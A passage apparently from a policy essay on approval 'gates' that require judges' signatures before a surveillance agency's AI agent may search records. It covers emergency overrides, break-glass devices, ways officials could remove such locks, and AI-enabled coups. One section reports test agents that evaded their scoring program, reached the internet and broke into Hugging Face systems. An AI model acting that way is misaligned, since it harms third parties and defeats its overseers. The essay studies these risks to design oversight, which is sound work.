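An emergency quorum requires fewer signatures. It has its own public key, which the gate accepts only for short-lived approvals of listed acts. Suppose each commissioner has a 0.6 chance of answering within ten minutes at night. The chance of reaching at least three of five is then 68 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for at least two. But under the earlier assumptions about compromised signers, requiring two signatures instead of three raises the yearly risk that an attacker controls enough signers from 0.12 to 2.3 per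 cent.

Adding signers works better than requiring one fewer signature. If the court trains four stand-ins and requires any three of the nine people to sign, the chance of getting an answer rises to 97.5 per cent, while the risk of compromise is 0.8 per cent. Both figures are better than with two of five, but four more people need keys, devices and security clearance. The 2024 amendment takes the same approach by naming a substitute for the Prime Minister.

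### Consent in advance and consent by silence

The commissioners can also sign before the emergency. A pre-signed permission is an approval with blanks:

1. The commissioners sign a form that allows searches for one person suspected of abduction, in two named databases, covering the past seven days. It allows 20 queries per emergency and three emergencies a week, and it expires after a month.
2. When an emergency occurs, two officers fill in the person's name and the reason, and both sign.
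3. The gate checks the commissioners' signatures on the form and the officers' signatures on the entries. It also checks that the agency has not used up its three emergencies.
4. The gate runs the search and queues a notice for the court.

The emergency override works even when the court's network is down. The agency could misuse it, but only for about 156 people a year, and the commissioners know this limit when they sign.

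Under a veto delay, the agency may act if nobody objects in time. The gate sends the request to the court, waits for a signed receipt, and then starts a timer of, say, 30 minutes. Any one commissioner can stop the request by signing a refusal before the timer runs out. Without the receipt, the agency could disconnect the court and treat the silence as consent. Even with it, a server can send a receipt while every commissioner is asleep, so a veto delay works better during working hours than at 02:00.

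### A sealed key that shows when it has been used

If the agency can reach nobody outside and no pre-signed form covers the situation, it may need a key it can use alone. The surveillance court's 2009 order to NSA had such an exception for threats to life. A code that the whole staff knows, as Blair alleged of the Minuteman crews, leaves no trace when used. A better emergency key would work only once and leave proof that it had been used.

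Hospitals call this kind of access "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. It means opening private information in an emergency without the usual credentials. Because speed matters so much in emergency care, de Oliveira, Bakas and colleagues (2020) designed a version for patients' files stored in the cloud, described in *A break-glass protocol based on ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption to access medical records*.

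*Break-glass Encryption* (Scafuro, 2019) defines the idea cryptographically. A user stores encrypted files with a cloud company, and the encryption can be broken exactly once, without a trusted third party. If the company breaks it without permission, the user can detect and prove it. If the user breaks it herself, perhaps because she has lost her password, the company still learns nothing about the files.

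Ordinary encryption can't record that data has been opened, because anyone with the key can decrypt a copy in private. The record has to come from something that nobody can copy, such as the hardware tokens that Scafuro uses.

In the running example, the agency is in the position of the cloud company, because it stores the encrypted records, and the judge is in the position of the user. But here the agency itself has to read the records in an emergency, so only two of the properties carry over, the single use and the proof. A device with both might work like this:

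1. The court places an emergency secret in a tamper-resistant device at the agency.
2. Every hour the court's server sends the device a new random number. The device signs the number together with the word "sealed" and sends it back.
3. To open the device, two officers insert their cards and enter a name and a reason. The device permanently records the opening and then releases the keys to that person's records.
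4. From then on the device can answer only "opened", and it releases nothing more until the court has reset it.
5. If no answer arrives, the court assumes that somebody has opened the device and sends an inspector.

Nobody knows in advance whom the emergency will concern, so the device must be able to produce keys for anyone. The judge's master secret should stay in her own security module, so the cameras and border desks could instead encrypt each new entry a second time, under a separate emergency secret that the court replaces every week. A device holding the current and previous secrets would always cover at least the past seven days, which matter most in an abduction. Breaking into it once would expose at most two weeks of records.

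The proof also depends on the agency using the device as intended. If engineers extract the secret with a physical attack like those on server processors, the device may keep reporting that it is sealed. Even when everything works, the court learns of the opening only after the agency has the keys.

### An override at two in the morning

These mechanisms work best in sequence, with the agency trying the safest one first. For the abducted child, the sequence might run as follows.

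- **02:00.** Two officers sign a declaration that names person 4471 and gives the reason. The AI agent may draft it, but holds neither officer's key, so it can't start an override by itself.
- **02:02.** The court's server rings the five commissioners and four stand-ins. Only two answer.
- **02:12.** The gate falls back on the pre-signed form, and the officers open the sealed device to get the keys. The agent may now search the number-plate and border records of person 4471 for the past seven days, with at most 20 queries. It may not search for her brother or her contacts, and it may not send commands to any other system.
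- **02:13.** After six queries the agent reports that a camera recorded her car near the coast at 01:40. Officers drive there.
- **06:12.** The permission lapses four hours after it began. It would have lapsed sooner if the agent had used all 20 queries. The gate erases the keys and refuses a second override for the same woman unless three commissioners approve it.
- **Noon.** By now the commissioners must have confirmed or refused the search. Until they confirm it, the agency may use the results only to find the child.

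An emergency override has to lapse automatically, because people forget to switch things off. In 2024 MI5 found that it had failed to remove access to a covert camera after the authorisation ended. IPCO reports that a review found ten more cases in which cameras kept taking pictures too long or staff cancelled the authorisation late. A gate that checks the time before every query would prevent this, provided the agency can't change the gate's clock.

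If the commissioners refuse approval at noon, the search will have been over for hours. They can order the agency to delete the six results, the agent's working copy and any report that includes them, but the officers will still know where the woman was on Friday night.

### What a later refusal can undo

A database search is about as reversible as surveillance gets, because it changes nothing in the database, but its consequences may be irreversible. In 2024 IPCO investigated nine potentially serious errors with communications data. Police had been trying to prevent death or injury to people in crisis, and administrative mistakes sent officers to the wrong addresses. Deleting the data afterwards could not undo those visits, though IPCO concluded that the residents had not suffered significant harm.

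Hacking is harder to reverse, since removing surveillance software from a phone usually means getting into the phone again. Section 110 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* therefore lets a Commissioner who refuses an urgent warrant authorise further interference, but only to stop what the agency started. A gate would need a similar permission, limited to removing the software, because blocking everything after a refusal would leave the software on the phone.

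The more easily a mistaken act can be reversed, the less certain an emergency has to be to justify an override. Let *p* be the chance that a declared emergency is genuine, *H* the harm if the gate blocks the act in a genuine emergency, and *W* the harm if it allows the act in a false one. Allowing the act does less harm on average than blocking it when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* > *W*/(*H* + *W*). If a wrongful search does a hundredth of the harm of a failed rescue, *p* has to be above about 1 per cent, but if the mistaken act is as harmful as the failed rescue, *p* has to be above 50 per cent. The rise in Priority 2 requests suggests that *p* would fall if the override were easy to use.

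| What the AI agent would do | What remains after a refusal | Suitable override |
|---|---|---|
| Search recent number-plate records | What officers remember and have done | Two officers, using a pre-signed form |
| Put surveillance software on a phone | Whatever the agency learned from the phone | Three commissioners or stand-ins |
| Disconnect a computer from a network | The hours of lost service | A pre-signed form for listed computers |
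| Wipe a computer or fire a weapon | The lost data, or the injuries and deaths | None |

For acts in the last row, the gate should fail closed. Inaction can be irreversible too, since a child may die while the agent waits for approval. But the agent can pass on what it has found to the police, and an officer can break down a door under her own legal powers without waiting for the gate. Delay is a more serious problem in a cyberattack that spreads in seconds, when no officer could respond in time. In that case, the designer can often choose a reversible act, such as disconnecting a hospital's infected computer instead of wiping it.

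### Emergencies at machine speed

The British rules are written for surveillance that is still going on when the Commissioner reviews it. Intercepting a suspect's calls takes days, so a refusal on the third working day can stop most of it, but the AI agent above finished in a minute. If the same agent ran one query a second from Friday evening until the Commissioner's deadline on Wednesday, it would make 453,600 queries. That is about a third of the 1.4 million items of communications data that British authorities other than the intelligence agencies obtained in 2024.

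The 829 urgent interception and hacking warrants of 2024 are therefore weak evidence of how often an agency with AI agents would declare an emergency. Until now, each emergency has also taken up officers' time, which discourages frivolous ones. An agent saves most of that time. A count of warrants also doesn't show how many people each one affects, and one override could cover one woman or everyone who passed a certain camera. IPCO has begun to examine in its inspections whether AI increases the scale, speed or depth of intrusion, but its published figures do not yet measure any of the three.

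A limit on queries and people is more useful for an AI system than a limit in working days, because it holds however fast the system works. A court that runs the approval system should publish how many people each override covered, how many queries the agent made before a commissioner saw the case, and what the agency deleted after a refusal. The court could collect some of these figures before launch by staging false alarms at random hours, with fictitious people in the databases, and timing the commissioners' responses.

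## Whether a government can be held by a lock it could remove

An emergency override bypasses the normal approval in a way the court has agreed to. A government can also create bypasses that nobody agreed to, because it owns the computers, employs the engineers and can often get the law changed.

### Four ways around the gate

The simplest way to remove the lock is for a minister to order the agency's engineers to delete the gate. If the judge has withheld the decryption keys, the minister would also have to order the cameras and border desks to start keeping a readable copy of what they record. In the running example, the agency still couldn't read September's records, but a month after the order it would have a month of new records it could read.

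The agency could instead leave the gate in place and buy or train a second AI system that has no gate. Tamper-resistant chips would not prevent this if the agency can still get ordinary chips.

Officials can also avoid the judge by reclassifying the task. The gate requires a signature only for tasks on a list, so an official might describe a search for one woman's movements as a test of data quality. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* addresses part of this problem by defining data about people as acquired as soon as it enters a system where the company's AI processes it, whatever the agency's own rules mean by "collection". A law on signed approvals could similarly list databases and actions, which a program can recognise however officials describe their purpose.

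Finally, ministers can put pressure on the keyholders. A judge with a permanent post is harder to pressure than a commissioner who wants another term or a university that depends on public grants. An outside organisation may give in quickly. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government told the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the government neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis. Anthropic objected but complied. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. A university guarding a key share might also comply with an order before challenging it, whereas a court could refuse an order it considered unlawful.

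The Greek telephone interception case of 2004 and 2005 shows how someone with access to a system can bypass its controls. Telephone exchanges have functions that copy a suspect's calls to the authorities once a warrant exists. Intruders switched on these functions in a mobile company's network without going through the normal warrant controls, and listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. A signature check can be bypassed in the same way, though the case is not a proven example of a state removing its own lock.

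### The people needed to remove a lock

The best reply to the sceptics starts from the fact that all of these methods need people to carry them out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. AI systems much more capable than those of 2025 could replace these people and obey a single person. O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) makes a similar argument about civil servants, who have their own duty to obey the law and may face prosecution for breaking it. An AI system built to obey would not have these reasons to refuse illegal orders.

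A lock would restore some of the ruler's dependence on other people. The agency would need the judge's consent for each search. To search without it, an official would need accomplices and time to remove the lock, and a way to hide the traces. Forethought proposes a similar arrangement for military AI, in which several high-ranking officials would have to approve orders and a court might be able to veto unlawful ones.

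The protection depends on how many people must take part in removing the gate and who chooses them. Suppose removing it takes five people, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing or telling somebody outside. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With twenty people it is 88 per cent. But if a minister can pick five loyal engineers, each with only a 2 per cent chance of doing either, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The court should therefore employ some of the technicians needed to change the gate, so that the minister can't choose them all.

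AI could also do the engineers' work. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could replace staff with obedient AI systems and have them build secret loyalties into the next generation of models. An agency head could use an obedient system to alter the lock, and might then need no accomplices. The lock restores the need for human cooperation only if changing it requires people who don't answer to the agency.

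Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but still expects them to reduce the risk, partly because many people would abuse power only if they came across an easy opportunity. A lock helps here because an official who is merely tempted would have to take a deliberate step to open the database. Forethought also expects leaders to find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that causes little inconvenience. The lock itself adds only milliseconds, but a judge who takes a day to answer a request gives ministers a respectable argument for removing it.

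Its later list of policy ideas mentions multi-party authorization only once, as one of four ways to make it harder to use autonomous weapons against domestic opponents, and does not identify the parties or describe a mechanism. Forethought's proposals for oversight include software that would report suspicious AI behaviour to a body such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. Such software could be adapted to alert the judge when somebody changes the gate, while she can still act.

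### Whom the cost of removal would stop

A single rogue official can't order engineers to remove the lock. He would have to break in or persuade an administrator to help, and most officials who want to look up a former partner would probably give up.

The difficulty and risk of removing the lock matter most when an agency head or other senior official acts without the rest of the government. The official can give orders, but the engineers can ask to see the judge's approval, and anyone who carries out the order risks prosecution if a later minister investigates. Secret projects still happen. A Georgian security department commissioned its own interception program, though courts later convicted some of the department's leaders. The official's best option is often a second system, which the judge can make less useful by withholding the keys to the data.

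If the whole executive wants to remove the lock, the lock can only delay the executive and make the removal more visible. In Georgia, the president's veto gave the Inspector's supporters time to object publicly, but parliament overrode it. A delay of some months is valuable when courts, legislators or voters can use it. It is much less valuable if the executive can prepare in secret, because the executive could remove the lock weeks before it planned to misuse the system.

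The argument about human cooperation doesn't apply to an outside intruder, who needs no accomplices. The Greek intruders, for example, didn't have to persuade a minister to change the warrant rules. How well the lock works against such people depends entirely on how secure it is.

### The Pentagon and a supplier's limits

Another reason for optimism, according to Forethought, is that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested this in 2026.

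The department was using Anthropic's Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion, reports that the company had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

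The response went well beyond cancelling a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

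Two courts then ruled differently on two designations, each made under a different law. On 27 August the California court set one aside. The judge, Rita Lin, called the government's record "slim" and found that officials had violated the company's free-speech rights by trying to make a public example of it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

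Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but in their view the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling does not bar the company's products from the rest of the federal government.

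Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, telling CNBC on 20 November that the company was still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions are broader than the two prohibitions described in the court's opinion.

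The government couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, as Forethought said, but it could punish the company and buy from another supplier, so the terms did not keep the department within their limits. A lock that exists only in one supplier's contract would have the same weakness. The law should require approval for the task itself, whichever supplier the agency uses.

Thayer (2026) sets out the department's objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether the system will work when the armed forces need it. A judge applying a statute has a better claim to refuse than a company applying its own policy, but a commander would have the same reason to fear a gate that fails closed.

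The dispute also provides some evidence that replacing an AI system takes time. The department's order in March allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Freedom Bunker reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. An agency that depends on a locked system may therefore need months to replace it. But if the agency runs the system on its own computers, it can delete the gate in the meantime.

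### What OpenAI's agreement adds

*Our agreement with the Department of War* describes OpenAI's own agreement, whose controls are closer to a lock than a written promise is. The company supplies its models only through the cloud, keeps control of its safety software and has security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI believes these controls make its limits easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract, though it also opposed Anthropic's designation.

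OpenAI's limits look similar to Anthropic's. SQ Magazine reports that the contract prohibits mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. CDO Magazine adds that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. But SQ Magazine also reports that the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and that the weapons clause applies where law or policy already requires human control. On that wording, the clause adds few new restrictions, and the main addition is that some controls are on OpenAI's computers, where the department's engineers can't delete them.

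This is mostly OpenAI's own account. The company has a commercial interest in keeping the contract and has seen what the government did to a competitor that refused. Still, the agreement suggests that the department will accept some technical controls run by outsiders if it can pursue any lawful use. The department might resist a judge's lock less than it resisted Anthropic's terms, because the judge would be enforcing a legal requirement. Neither contract tests this, since neither gives a court a role in approving the department's tasks.

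### An agent that attacks the check

The AI system may also try to get past the gate without anyone ordering it to. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Perez recounts that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be kept apart, found a way to communicate, reached the open internet and tried to evade the program that was scoring them. About 700 broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

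A gate, like that scoring program, is an automated check between an agent and its goal. The designers of a software gate should therefore keep it out of the agent's reach and have someone outside the agency watch for activity that bypasses it. The judge also can't assume that an agent will stay within its approval just because the agency started it separately from the others.

Perez's wider study offers some evidence that a legal duty to stop is not enough. He examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. In cases involving AI agents where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system rather than the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents. The study also covers AI harm in general, so it is only indirect evidence about locks on government agencies.

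### Training the AI to refuse

One alternative to a lock is an AI system that refuses unlawful orders, as a conscientious official would. It could object to a task that nobody had thought to put on the gate's list, so renaming a task might not get it past the system. It also doesn't need a judge to be available at all hours.

But legality is often hard to judge from a single request. Forethought notes that an AI system may lack the context to know whether an action is illegal, and that military leaders could use other AI systems to help write persuasive justifications. Somebody with enough access could also retrain the model to stop refusing. O'Keefe, who has argued for law-following AI, accepts that laws have gaps and that a clever system will be good at finding them.

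An executive branch can replace a model whose refusals it dislikes, which adds a political difficulty. In the Anthropic case, the government used Claude's refusals as evidence that the model was unreliable.

Training and signatures can each make up for weaknesses in the other. In the running example, an official might tell the agent that the judge has approved a search of the brother's records. A law-following agent might believe him, but the gate would reject the query because no signed approval covers it. A judge might also sign an approval without noticing that the agency wants to track a political opponent, and the agent might recognise this from other files it has read.

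### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe's proposal moves the decision from the individual search to the AI system as a whole. Congress would first list protected uses, which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and military deployments within the country. AI would be illegal in these areas unless Congress approved a particular system:

1. The agency develops and tests a prototype, for which it needs no special approval.
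2. The president sends Congress a proposal that describes the system, its safeguards, its users, its permitted purposes and any changes the agency may make later.
3. Congress negotiates amendments and votes on the proposal as an ordinary law, which takes effect with the president's signature or over his veto.
4. Federal employees who knowingly deploy an unapproved system face civil and criminal penalties, as do suppliers who knowingly help them.

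O'Keefe compares this with the Senate's power to confirm senior officials, because one AI system might eventually do the work of an entire department. He also proposes a new research office to give Congress its own experts. He argues that leaving the executive to supervise itself would be worse than relying on Congress, even if Congress is gridlocked and poorly equipped for technical decisions.

Congress would not review each search, so a rogue official could still misuse an approved system. An agency could also disguise a real deployment as a test or a narrow AI system, since both are exempt. O'Keefe recognises this danger with testing and says the law must define "testing" carefully.

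The proposal could make a signature lock much harder to remove legally. Congress could make the lock a condition of approval, prohibit changes to it, and provide that removing it cancels the approval. An engineer ordered to remove the lock could then refuse by citing the criminal penalties for helping to run an illegal system.

### Running the system outside the agency

The agency could also use an AI system that somebody else runs. The framework on government AI contracts would require this for sensitive uses. On isolated networks and local devices, where the company can't monitor or suspend the service, the framework would allow only models stripped of their general abilities to select targets and profile people. Those abilities should be removed thoroughly enough that restoring them isn't worthwhile.

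The framework's author expected both sides of such a deal to resist. He thought Google's cloud business would push contracts through any loophole and the Pentagon wouldn't want any terms. Even a willing company may see little, because, as Forethought notes, government contracts often require it to keep no data. It could then block a request as it arrives but couldn't review a month of searches for a pattern.

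The outside operator could be a court service instead of a company. The court service could run the gate, or even the whole system, but it would need many more engineers than guarding a signing key requires. The operator would also see sensitive records unless the system kept them encrypted.

The alternatives protect against different adversaries:

| Adversary | AI trained to refuse | Approval by Congress | Running outside the agency |
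|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue official | May refuse a suspicious request | Can limit who uses the system, but doesn't check each search | Operator can block a request |
| Senior officials | They can retrain or replace the model | Criminal penalties may deter them and their suppliers | They need the operator's help or another system |
| Whole executive | It can replace the model | Works only while Congress is willing to resist | It can punish or replace a company |
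| Outside intruder | Doesn't stop direct theft of the data | Congress can require better security | Operator becomes another target |
| The AI agent | Fails if the training has failed | Tests may reveal a problem before approval | Separate staff can suspend the agent |

If the whole executive tries to get around them, all three depend on an outside institution that is willing to resist. A signature lock does too, but it can be combined with the others so that more than one institution has to give way. Suppose Congress requires the lock, a separate operator runs the gate, and the judge withholds the keys to the records. To search the brother's records secretly, the agency would have to break the law, get the operator to ignore the missing signature, and obtain a key from the judge. If the agency had a readable copy of the records, however, it could avoid both the operator and the judge.
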